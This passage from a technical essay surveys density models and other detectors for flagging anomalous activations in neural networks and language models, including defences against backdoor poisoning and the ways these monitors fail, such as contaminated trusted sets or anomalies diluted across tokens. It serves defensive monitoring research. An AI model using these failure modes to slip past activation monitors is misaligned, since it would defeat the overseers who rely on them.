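Learning is most likely to go wrong at D. The coupling layer has to switch from one shift and scale to the other somewhere between *a* = 0 and *a* = 5, but it has few examples from which to learn where. Only about three trusted activations in 1,000 have a first coordinate between 0.5 and 2.5. If the network is halfway through the switch at 2.5, it shifts D's second coordinate by −2.5 and multiplies the result by about 3.2, which gives exactly 0, the most probable value. Even if the rest of the flow is perfect, D's score drops from 313.8 to 3.1,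 and the detector accepts it.

More layers would help, but a flow is continuous in both directions, and *DAAIN* (von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues, 2021) points out that such maps preserve topology. A flow that starts from a single Gaussian therefore leaves a bridge between the two groups, as a continuous decoder does. More stretching can make the bridge thinner but can't remove it.

If D's latent lies near the centre of the Gaussian, flagging D at the threshold of 4.5 requires the volume factor to be about 360 times smaller at D than at the centre of a group. An ordinary network seems able to do this. It could not match D's true density, which would take another 134 orders of magnitude, but detection doesn't require that.

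Another option is to start from a distribution that already has several peaks. *Start Where the Data Are* (2026) does this for one-step generators of data on curved spaces such as spheres and tori, where a simple starting distribution leaves spurious samples in regions that hold little data. Starting from a fitted mixture reduced the share of generated protein residues with outlying angles from 12.1 to 0.55 per cent. A generator that produces spurious samples between groups has the same fault as a detector that accepts D, although these generators are not coupling flows and the experiment tested samples, not detection.

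### Why a foreign image can be more probable

In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, gave higher likelihood to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, than to their own training images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite a later measurement in which a flow called Glow had an AUROC of 0.064 on this pair of datasets. This means that when a house number was compared with a CIFAR-10 image, Glow rated the house number as more normal 93.6 per cent of the time. Other detectors exceed 0.90 on the same pair.

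The failure also occurs with other flows and image sets. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the flow RealNVP on ImageNet, and it assigned higher likelihood to celebrity portraits and house numbers than to ImageNet. Diffusion models have the same problem. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.091 for diffusion likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations, which have different consequences for a detector on activations.

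**Local pixel correlations.** Kirichenko and colleagues trace the problem to what coupling layers learn. A layer can raise the likelihood by making its log-scale *g* large, but only if *b* + *c*(*a*) is close to zero. Otherwise the latent ends up far from the origin, which lowers the likelihood by more than the large *g* raised it. The network therefore learns to predict one set of pixels from another. With the usual checkerboard split, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours of nearly the same colour, so copying them works on almost any image. A flow trained on pictures of clothing, with no digits in its training data, predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as easily.

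They then made the task harder by splitting images into a top and a bottom half, which should have forced the flow to learn what the objects look like. Instead, an early layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it. This happened with images of both digits and clothes. Narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers improved detection, as did training the flow on high-level features extracted from the images.

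They also make a broader argument that doesn't depend on pixels. Any model that doesn't fit its training set perfectly places some probability outside it, and moving that probability from one outside region to another doesn't change the training objective. The architecture, rather than the trusted set, therefore determines where that probability goes. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that flows have the capacity to tell two image sets apart when explicitly trained to do so, but the ordinary training objective doesn't require it.

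Some coordinates of an activation vector may predict others by rules that hold for every input the network processes, much as neighbouring pixels predict each other in an image. A flow that learned mainly those rules would assign high density to anomalies that satisfy them.

Samples may almost never fall near the point where a distribution's density is highest. In a standard Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates, nearly all samples lie within about two units of a sphere with radius 64, in a thin shell called the typical set. The density at the centre of the sphere is nevertheless e²⁰⁴⁸ times that of a typical sample. An anomaly closer to the centre than this shell therefore gets a higher likelihood than the normal examples in it.

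The remedy is to flag scores that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Barkley and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.870 for such a typicality test at telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN. The AUROC was only 0.548 against CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like CIFAR-10's. Kirichenko and colleagues note that the test can't detect anomalies whose likelihoods have the same distribution as those of normal data.

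With the same change, a Mahalanobis detector would rate the exact mean of the trusted set as the most suspicious point. But a realistic version of D would lie between the groups in a few directions and have ordinary noise in the other four thousand, so its total would look typical and it would pass.

**Misestimation.** According to Kim and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2021) hold that the models get the density wrong. If that is the only problem, better models should detect anomalies better. The evidence from images is mixed, since Zhang and colleagues found cases where a model with better likelihoods detected anomalies less well. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, looked for the same effect in activations and did not find it. They trained many diffusion models on the activations of DINOv2,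 an image network, varying the depth, learning rate and training time. The models that gave held-out normal activations higher likelihood also detected anomalies better.

**Dependence on coordinates.** Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue that even a perfect density model can fail to detect anomalies, because density depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. For example, we can replace each value of a toy feature's size with the share of normal values below it. A size of 5 becomes 0.5, and B's size of 50 becomes a number just below 1. This step is invertible, so it loses no information, but it spreads the normal values evenly between 0 and 1. Their density is then 1 everywhere in that range, so B has the same density as the most ordinary activation.

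Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out when density is the right score. The best score is the ratio of the anomalies' density to the density of normal data. If the anomalies are spread uniformly, the numerator is constant, so ranking by low normal density is optimal. Scoring by density therefore amounts to assuming that anomalies are uniform in the chosen coordinates. That assumption would be clearly false in the rescaled version of the toy feature, where anomalies like B all lie close to the upper end.

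This objection matters less for activations than it may seem to. Any invertible linear change, such as standardising each coordinate, multiplies every density by the same constant and so does not change their ranking. Nonlinear steps, such as taking logarithms or moving to another layer, can change the ranking, and nothing guarantees that anomalies are uniformly distributed in any of these representations.

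Kamkari and colleagues (2024) look at local dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary around a given point. According to Kim and colleagues, the method uses this number to measure how simple an image is, then sets thresholds on both the number and the likelihood. The method works because probability is density multiplied by volume. Suppose the region around a simple kind of image is ten times narrower than usual in 100 directions. Its volume is then 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller, so even if its density is 10⁹⁰ times higher, it holds only a ten-billionth as much probability. A model can therefore give such images very high density and almost never generate one.

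These accounts are compatible. Local correlations could explain which foreign images receive the spare probability, and low dimension could explain how a tiny amount of that probability produces such a high density. Only the first account is specific to images; the others apply to any density model with enough coordinates, and language model activations have thousands.

### Flows on tables, embeddings and activations

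Kim and colleagues tested whether the puzzle appears outside images. They trained a simple flow on half of the normal rows in each of 47 tabular datasets, then tested it on the other half together with the anomalies. Its mean AUROC was 0.8575, the highest of 14 detectors, compared with 0.8363 for the runner-up and 0.7715 for PCA. The flow ranked first or second on 40 per cent of the datasets. Each detector used one configuration throughout, chosen for its average AUROC on these same datasets, so all the scores are probably slightly too high.

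They attribute the success to low dimension and weak correlations. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, compared with 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Their choice of flow may also have helped. They used NICE, an early flow whose coupling layers shift but never rescale in response to the input, so the determinant is the same for every input. The ranking then depends only on the latent's distance from the origin, and NICE cannot raise an input's likelihood through large scales, the mechanism Kirichenko and colleagues blame.

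Another part of the study used data closer to activations, namely embeddings that pretrained networks computed from images and texts. The table compares the flow with the best of six other deep detectors.

| Embeddings of | Flow | Best other deep detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.953 | 0.941 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.946 | 0.938 |
| MVTecAD (industrial defects) | 0.910 | 0.887 |
| AG News | 0.759 | 0.725 |
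| 20 Newsgroups | 0.655 | 0.609 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.619 | 0.605 |
| SVHN | 0.584 | 0.577 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.501 | 0.540 |

Kim and colleagues count a result as the likelihood puzzle only if most rival detectors beat the flow by more than a trivial margin, which reasonably separates a fault in the model from a hard dataset. By that standard the flow does well on embeddings, since it either beats the other detectors or fails along with them. Someone who has to rely on the detector will care more about the flow's own scores, and a score of 0.501 is no better than chance. On IMDb and SVHN, the embeddings contain little of the information that distinguishes anomalies from normal data, and a better density model can't add it.

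Von Baußnern and colleagues had less success with an earlier flow fitted to raw activations. They monitored a network that labels each pixel of a street scene, sampling 1,784 of its internal activations spread evenly over positions and layers. They fitted the flow using only ordinary scenes, then tested it on scenes with added fog or frost, altered colours or a vertical flip, and on adversarial attacks. The flow did not give these anomalies lower likelihood than ordinary scenes, so the researchers abandoned likelihood and used the flow only to compute latents.

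They then compared scores on those latents. The squared distance from the origin, which is the latent part of −log *p* up to a constant, reached an average AUROC of 0.673, and a Mahalanobis distance fitted to the latents reached 0.567. A histogram score, which rates each latent's value by how rare it is and sums the ratings, did best at 0.723. At the usual 95 per cent operating point, it still either missed about 62 per cent of anomalies or had a false-alarm rate of about 62 per cent, depending on which class counts as positive. These figures are the best over several versions of the model. If the flow had fitted well, its latents would have followed a standard Gaussian and the histograms would have added little, so their lead is a sign of a poor fit.

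### From flows to diffusion

Coupling layers restrict what a flow can learn in each step. Flow matching, a form of diffusion model, removes that restriction by moving activations gradually. It mixes a normal activation *h* with Gaussian noise ε in proportion τ,

*h*_τ = (1 − τ)*h* + τε,

so that τ = 0 gives the clean activation and τ = 1 pure noise. Along this straight line, the velocity is ε − *h*. A neural network *u* sees only *h*_τ and τ, and training minimises

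E‖*u*(*h*_τ, τ) − (ε − *h*)‖².

The paths between many pairs of activation and noise pass through the same point, so the network learns their average velocity there. It generates a new activation by starting from noise and following the velocity backwards from τ = 1 to τ = 0 in small steps.

Following it forwards turns an activation into a latent, which makes the whole process an invertible flow. The determinant becomes an integral along the path,

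log *p*(*h*) = log *p*_Z(*z*) + ∫₀¹ tr(∂*u*/∂*h*_τ) dτ.

The trace measures how fast nearby paths spread apart. Computing it exactly takes one operation for each coordinate, so practitioners estimate it from a few random directions, as Cao, Lu and colleagues describe in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

A diffusion model is closely related to the denoising autoencoder. The network's velocity implies a guess at the clean activation, *ĥ* = *h*_τ − τ*u*(*h*_τ, τ), and the squared error of that guess is τ² times the training loss. The model is therefore a denoiser for every noise level. Denoising at a single level gives only the slope of the density, but integrating across levels recovers its height. An exact diffusion density therefore has no blind spot at the point between two groups where the slope is zero. The model still starts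 from a single Gaussian, though, so a learned one can leave a bridge of probability between the groups, as a coupling flow can.

The likelihood puzzle also appears in a different model, a speech generator, where Cao and colleagues found that a likelihood for the whole recording averages away a single mispronounced sound. They got better results from the velocities over that sound. A detector on activations that adds up evidence over a long text has the same weakness.

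### Diffusion density on image network activations

Ding and colleagues show both the pixel problem and a possible fix. Their diffusion model of CIFAR-10's pixels gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but a diffusion model of the activations near the output of an image classifier ranked the two sets correctly. Their explanation is that images of similar things can be far apart in pixels, whereas a trained classifier groups them by content.

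They then used ImageNet as the normal data and four other image sets as anomalies. They compared three detectors that need no labels: the diffusion density, the distance to the nearest trusted activations, and a score that is essentially PCA's reconstruction error. The table gives the average AUROC for several of the networks they monitored.

| Network monitored | Diffusion density | Nearest neighbours | PCA-style residual |
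|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.929 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| Swin | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.929 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.870 |
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |

The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of detector. Diffusion density won clearly on one network, lost clearly on another, and trailed nearest neighbours on three further classifiers. Ding and colleagues suspect that it does worse on the older convolutional networks because their activations have more coordinates, 2,048 or more against 768 for ViT, and need a larger density model. On one image set with MAE, density had an AUROC of 0.414, which is worse than chance, but the other two detectors also scored below 0.5.

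Järve and colleagues ran a similar test on a smaller classifier. The diffusion density had an AUROC of 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as the anomaly, and 0.731 with the roles reversed. Scoring only the latent at the end of the path, without the integral that makes the density exact, gave 0.885 and 0.722, so the integral contributed almost nothing to detection.

### On language models, no better than one ellipsoid

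Barkley and colleagues provide the closest test so far of a diffusion prior on language model activations. They average a text's activations over its tokens and train a small diffusion model on the averages. Instead of the full density, they use its slope and curvature at one low noise level. If *q* = ∇log *p* is the slope, the score starts from

*T*(*h*) = ‖*q*‖² / (−tr ∇*q*).

For a standard Gaussian with *n* coordinates, this is ‖*h*‖²/*n*, which is close to 1 in the typical set and 0 at the centre. The detector learns which values of *T* are usual on trusted texts and flags values that are unusually high or low. Unlike denoising error, it can therefore flag a slope of zero.

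They compared it with the one-cloud Mahalanobis distance on two benchmarks. CLINC150 consists of requests to a virtual assistant, and the anomalies are requests of a kind the assistant doesn't support. In SST, the normal texts are film reviews and the anomalies come from other text collections.

| Language model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, diffusion | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
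| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The two detectors are practically tied on the largest model, but the diffusion detector is sometimes far worse on the smaller ones. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the monitored network improves, and their results on image networks follow the same pattern. The diffusion model trains in two minutes and takes about 5 milliseconds per text, but the Mahalanobis distance needs even less compute.

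The tie is somewhat discouraging for flexible priors. A diffusion model can flag D, which an ellipsoid can't, so a tie suggests that few anomalies in these benchmarks resemble D. The anomalies are texts on unfamiliar subjects, so they hardly test whether a detector notices known features in a strange combination, let alone a familiar-looking text that the network processes in an unusual way.

### The Generative Latent Prior

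In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (February 2026), Luo, Feng and colleagues introduced the Generative Latent Prior, the most ambitious density model of activations so far. They trained flow-matching models on one billion single-token activations from the middle layer of Llama models run on web text. The loss fell smoothly as computing power increased, and each 60-fold increase halved the distance to an estimated floor. The largest model for Llama 1B has 3.3 billion parameters, more than Llama 1B itself.

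Rebuilding an activation works as follows:

1. Standardise each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Mix the activation with an equal part of Gaussian noise, which corresponds to τ = 0.5.
3. Follow the learned velocity back to τ = 0 in 20 steps.
4. Undo the standardisation.

The noise acts as a bottleneck. It destroys some of the activation's detail, which the model replaces using what it has learned about normal activations. With more noise, the model can change the activation more.

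By Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and covariance of two sets of activations, the prior's samples were closer to real activations than a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions were. For Llama 1B, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for samples the prior generated from pure noise and 1.99 for the reconstructions. Two samples of real activations differ by 0.22, so the prior came fairly close to that floor. For the larger Llama 8B, the gap between the prior and the autoencoder was narrower, at 5.93 against 6.91, and two samples of real activations differed by 2.60.

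The other measurement is how much Llama 8B's loss at predicting text rises when reconstructions replace its activations. It rose by 0.051 with the prior and by 0.198 with a sparse autoencoder. Luo and colleagues suggest that the sparse reconstructions lie further from the manifold because sparsity makes them less accurate.

No published work appears to have tested the prior as an anomaly detector. Luo and colleagues suggest only as future work that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations. The nearest evidence comes from a protein model. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) trained such a prior on the activations of ESM-2, a network that reads amino acid sequences. They then steered the activations by adding a fixed direction, which turned them by up to about 33 degrees without changing their length. The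 average loss doubled from 0.869 to 1.743, and one pass of adding and removing noise lowered it to 0.944.

So the loss responds to a large push in an unusual direction, much like A. But these are averages, and we can't calculate a detection rate from them without knowing how much the loss varies on normal activations.

The same experiments showed a bias in the rebuilding step. Without steering, repeated correction and resampling made both hydrophilic and hydrophobic proteins more hydrophobic. Without the correction, both kinds drifted towards the middle. Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that projecting towards high density itself pushes activations towards whatever is typical under the prior. A detector that measured how far the prior moves an activation would therefore tend to flag rare but normal activations.

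### What closeness to the real distribution leaves open

The Fréchet distance is little help in judging detection because it compares only means and covariances. A single Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the toy data would have a distance of zero from the true distribution, yet it accepts D. More demanding comparisons of samples are also limited, because samples show where a model puts most of its probability, while the likelihood puzzle concerns density in places the model almost never samples.

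Faithful reconstruction of normal activations is no better as evidence that a detector works, as the CMS autoencoder showed. Detection depends on what happens to abnormal activations, and even an ideal model can fail on them.

Suppose a flow-matching model has learned the toy distribution perfectly, and we rebuild the test points with the settings Luo and colleagues use. Half noise moves about one normal activation in ten to the other group, with a squared error of roughly 40. D lands in one group or the other with an error of about 10, and C with about 25, so both C and D pass at a threshold that allows 5 per cent false alarms. A's abnormal third coordinate shrinks only from 2 to about 1.4, which adds 0.3 to its error, less than the usual change in the size of its normal feature. Only B has an unusually large error, although all four points are easy to flag using the model's own density.

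Some of these problems are easy to fix. Averaging the error over many draws of noise would separate C and D from normal activations again, and measuring the error in standard deviations would expose A. Using the density directly would catch all four in this example, but could run into the likelihood puzzle in thousands of dimensions. Even with a good prior, one still has to choose among these scores, and nobody has compared them on a language model's activations with anomalies of known kinds.

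The prior also treats each token's activation separately, which Luo and colleagues list as a limitation. If every activation in a text is ordinary and only their sequence is strange, the model will assign each one an ordinary density, however good the model is.

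## Choosing the trusted data, the score and the threshold

Besides the reconstruction model, the designer of a detector has to choose which examples to train it on, what score to compute from it, where in the network to read activations, and how high the score must be to raise an alarm. A bad choice in any of these can make the detector fail even if the model is good.

### How broad the trusted set should be

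Broadening the trusted set reduces false alarms on harmless new inputs, but it also makes the set more likely to contain anomalies that the model learns as normal. If the trusted set for the toy data held only activations with the first feature on, every activation near (0, 5, 0) would look anomalous, and half of all normal inputs would raise an alarm. If the set also included a few activations with both features on, the model could learn to accept C.

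For a language model, it makes sense to vary the subject, language, length and difficulty of the trusted inputs as widely as possible, but to include only inputs on which there is good reason to trust the model's behaviour. Months of unchecked user traffic would cover nearly all harmless inputs, but might also include some attacks. Johnston and colleagues used only easy questions as trusted data, so their detectors could flag a question just because it was hard.

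Checking trusted examples takes work, so it matters how many a detector needs. Keenan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.988 on one backdoored image classifier with just 50 trusted images, and gained little from using more than 250. But their method compares losses and doesn't have to estimate the distribution of activations. An ordinary Mahalanobis distance on 4,096 coordinates requires at least 4,097 examples, because the covariance matrix has no inverse with fewer.

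### When the trusted set already contains the backdoor

Suppose a backdoor adds 8 to the third coordinate of some activations in the first toy group, producing points near (5, 0, 8), and that these make up 1 per cent of the trusted set. Two-component PCA fitted on clean data would give each of these points an error of 64. In the contaminated data, the third axis has a variance of about 0.64, while normal variation in feature strength contributes only 0.51, so PCA keeps the third axis and discards the strength direction. The backdoored points now have an error of almost zero, while normal activations average about 0.5. The detector also passes A, even though the trusted set contains nothing like it.

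The evidence is now in the latents instead of the residual. The backdoored points lie about ten standard deviations out along the second latent, so a latent distance would still catch them. A lies only about two standard deviations out and would probably pass.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for poisoned examples in these leading directions. They start from a developer who has training data that an attacker may have tampered with, but the method could also clean a trusted set. If a share *r* of the examples is poisoned and their mean differs from the clean mean by Δ, the covariance of the whole set is

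Σ = (1 − *r*)Σ_clean + *r*Σ_poison + *r*(1 − *r*)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds variance along the direction that separates the two groups. If it adds enough, that direction becomes the leading one. The procedure is:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Collect the activations for each label and subtract their mean.
3. Find the leading principal direction and score each example by its squared projection onto it.
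4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added, and retrain.

Tran and colleagues prove that this direction separates the groups if ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/*r*, where σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. To meet this condition, the means must be about 8σ apart with 10 per cent poison and about 24σ apart with 1 per cent. The direction can still separate the groups when the condition isn't met.

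They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark to the 5,000 images of one class. In their main results, at most 57 poisoned images remained after the removal step, and often none did. The retrained network then misclassified marked images about as often as a network trained on clean data did. The method didn't work on raw pixels, where the signal was too weak.

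Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reduce the activations for each label to ten dimensions and split them into two clusters. With 10 per cent of each MNIST class poisoned, the clusters matched the clean and poisoned examples with 99.97 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.6 per cent for clusters of raw images. The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so a further check is needed to tell whether one is poisoned. The most reliable check was to retrain without the suspect cluster and see whether the new network's predictions for the excluded examples matched their labels.

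Neither method needs trusted data, but both work poorly when few training examples are poisoned. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested them on CIFAR-10 with a one-pixel trigger. With 500 poisoned images, the spectral method cut the attack's success rate from 94.2 to 0.4 per cent. With 250, the rate fell only from 89.0 to 88.0 per cent. With 125, it rose from 62.7 to 83.4 per cent because the method removed clean images instead of poisoned ones. Clustering failed in all three cases.

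Hayase and colleagues explain that the direction separating poison from clean data often has too little variance to be the leading one. This also holds for the contaminated toy data when both groups are pooled, because the leading direction still mostly reflects which feature is active. SPECTRE therefore estimates the mean and covariance of the clean majority with robust statistics, which a small share of contaminated data can't shift much. It then rescales the data so that clean examples have equal variance in every direction. The backdoored toy points would then lie 80 standard deviations out along the third axis.

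SPECTRE reduced the success rate of every pixel attack to 0.2 per cent or less. In a single-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, it removed 124 of them. When it used an ordinary covariance instead of a robust one, it removed only 51, because the poisoned images had inflated the variance used to detect them.

Robust estimation needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the dimension. For 4,096 coordinates, that is roughly 17 million examples even before allowing for the share of poison, while each CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000. SPECTRE therefore first projects the activations onto their *k* leading directions, but no fixed *k* worked for every attack. In the worst case, SPECTRE removed none of the poison with *k* = 20 and 4 per cent with *k* = 100. Choosing *k* separately for each data set raised the worst case to 87 per cent.

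Later results are mixed. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found that SPECTRE separated poisoned examples from clean ones in some image sets but not others. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves, in a simplified setting, that a second model trained only on data that passes SPECTRE's filter does not learn the backdoor. Small amounts of poison remain the main concern. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), poisoning 1 per cent of the training data made attacks on code models succeed every time.

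The harm from contamination also depends on whether the contaminating examples match the anomaly the detector is meant to catch. Keenan and colleagues put backdoored images into their trusted set. When 5 per cent of the set carried the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of their best variant fell from 0.997 to 0.878. With a different trigger, it stayed at 0.997. Even a different trigger might harm a reconstruction model, since in the toy example one backdoor in the trusted data made the model treat a whole direction as normal, so other anomalies along it could go undetected.

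### Limiting what a model can learn from rare examples

Another approach is to leave the contamination in place and stop the model from memorising it. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) does this with differential privacy, a technique designed to protect personal data. Training is differentially private if changing one example alters the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. To achieve this, each training step limits the length of every example's gradient, which is its contribution to the weight update, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. The model can still learn patterns that thousands of examples share, but the noise hides most rare ones.

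Autoencoders trained on handwritten digits mixed with some printed letters were tested on detecting new letters. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of the detector's flags that are real anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that it flags.

| Noise scale | 0.1% letters in training | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.882 | 0.681 |
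| 1 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.801 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| 10 | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.975 |
| 50 | 0.921 | 0.908 | 0.916 | 0.903 |

Noise helped most when contamination was heavy. With few letters in the training data, strong noise made detection slightly worse, and at a noise scale of 50 the model no longer trained properly. The right amount of noise therefore depends on how contaminated the data are, which the user usually doesn't know.

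Du and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the gap between a model's loss on outliers and on normal data, but the limit weakens exponentially with the number of outliers. With 60 outliers, the fewest in these experiments, the limit is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.007, which is far stricter than usual. The evidence for this defence is therefore experimental. Du and colleagues report that it also improved backdoor detection in a small test on MNIST. However, several hundred examples with the same trigger form a shared pattern, and noise strong enough to hide it would probably also hide normal groups of the same size, which the detector would then flag.

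### One model, several verdicts

The sparse autoencoder from the toy example, with the true dictionary and two latents allowed, shows how much the choice of score matters. The table lists its residual and feature count, which were used earlier, along with a third score.

| Point | Squared residual | Features above 0.5 | Largest feature, standard deviations from its usual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 0, 2) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
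| B (50, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 45 |
| C (5, 5, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D (2.5, 2.5, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| E (5, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The residual is the right score for content that the model can't reconstruct, as in A. A distance on the latents suits familiar content at an unusual strength, as in B. A score for unusual sets of active features detects C and D. E looks normal on all three scores.

Another option is to train the dictionary on untrusted inputs as well and look for newly active features, which are latents that hardly ever fire on trusted inputs. If this autoencoder had learned the third axis that way, A would activate a new latent and A's residual would drop to zero. Enlarging the dictionary while still using the residual as the score can therefore make the detector worse.

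Combining scores makes sense when it is unclear which kind of anomaly to expect, but adding the raw values would let the score with the largest scale dominate. A simple alternative is to compare each score with its own distribution on trusted examples held out from fitting, and flag an input if any score is extreme enough. If three scores each have a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the combined rate can reach 3 per cent. Limiting each to a third of 1 per cent keeps the combined rate at or below 1 per cent.

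Hayase and colleagues found similar disagreements between scores on real activations. They scored the same rescaled data by squared length, which counts all directions equally, and by the projection onto the leading direction alone. With one trigger and 500 poisoned images, squared length left 3 poisoned images in the data and the leading direction left 118. With three triggers and 62 poisoned images, squared length left 22 and the leading direction left 5. Their own score gives more weight to directions in which the rescaled data varies more than clean data would, and it left 0 poisoned images in the first test and 5 in the second.

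### Which layer, which token and how many inputs

Backdoor defences for image classifiers tend to work best on late layers. Tran and colleagues removed the most poison at the second-to-last block of their network, and Chen and colleagues got better results from the last hidden layer than from several layers combined. The attacks in both studies changed the labels of the poisoned examples, so the trigger strongly predicted the new label and training favoured amplifying it. SAID, by contrast, detected unfamiliar images better when it included intermediate layers.

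A language model produces an activation for every token. The last token of the prompt is a natural choice for a detector because the model starts its answer there. One Mahalanobis detector that Keenan and colleagues used on Gemma 2 2B reads this token's activations at eight of the model's 26 layers. But this detector can't detect an anomaly that begins while the model is writing its answer.

Averaging the scores of all tokens covers the whole text but dilutes brief anomalies. If one token in 200 scores ten standard deviations above the mean and the others vary independently, the average rises by only 0.7 of its own standard deviation. Taking the highest token score avoids dilution but creates false alarms. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate per token, almost every normal text of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one flagged token. Flagging only 1 per cent of such texts would require a rate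 per token of about one in 100,000, again assuming independence.

Scoring inputs in batches can reveal anomalies that look normal individually, because inputs that trigger the same backdoor resemble each other. Keenan and colleagues compared batch scoring with single-input scoring on backdoored image classifiers, using a rating on which 0.5 means no benefit and 1 means a perfect defence. With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, their best single-input method averaged 0.93 and batch scoring averaged 0.97. Batch scoring also perfectly separated the two personas of a quirky arithmetic model.

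These figures probably overstate how much batch scoring helps in practice. Nearly half of the test images carried the trigger, so the anomalies could easily form a cluster, which one anomaly among 10,000 inputs can't do. Batch scoring also doesn't help with every anomaly. With CIFAR-10 as normal, it raised the AUROC on very different images from 0.904 to 0.939 but lowered it on similar ones from 0.865 to 0.852. An operator who has to block a harmful answer before the user sees it also can't wait to collect a batch.

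### The threshold and the base rate

Setting a threshold from held-out trusted examples requires choosing an acceptable false alarm rate. Keenan and colleagues mention 5 per cent as a possible target. As an alternative, they mention a threshold that adapts to the running statistics of incoming scores. An adaptive threshold can adjust to harmless changes in usage, but a large number of anomalies would raise it too.

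Most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a detector monitors one million inputs, of which 100 are anomalies. If it catches 90 per cent of the anomalies and flags 1 per cent of the normal inputs, it raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones.

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 100 | 90 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only about one flag in 112 is a real anomaly. This is still useful, since someone searching at random would have to check 10,000 inputs to find one. But a reviewer who sees more than a hundred false alarms for every real anomaly may stop taking the flags seriously.

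The AUROC does not reflect this problem. A detector with these error rates would normally have an AUROC of about 0.95 or more, whether anomalies made up half of the inputs or one in 10,000. Du and colleagues report AUPR for this reason. But letters made up 9 per cent of the images in their test of new letters, and the same detector would have a lower AUPR if letters were rarer.

For about half of the flags to be real anomalies, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01 per cent while detection stayed at 90 per cent. Raising the threshold that far would usually make the detector miss more anomalies. Such a threshold is also hard to set accurately, because 10,000 held-out trusted examples would contain, on average, only one that exceeds it.

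A second check can help more. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor to catch most candidates, then checking those with their slower method. If the second check also caught 90 per cent of anomalies and flagged 1 per cent of normal inputs, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 81 anomalies and about 100 normal inputs would remain. Their method takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, so checking the 10,089 flagged inputs would take 34 hours on one processor, compared with 139 days for all the inputs. It is doubtful that the mistakes are independent, and Keenan and colleagues have not measured how often the two kinds of detector make the same ones.

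### What a low error does not certify

Reviewers need some explanation of why the detector flagged an input, and a reconstruction model with readable latents seems to provide one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed the most readable so far, the natural language autoencoder (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One language model turns an activation into a short text, which takes the place of the latents, and another turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for low reconstruction error.

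Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

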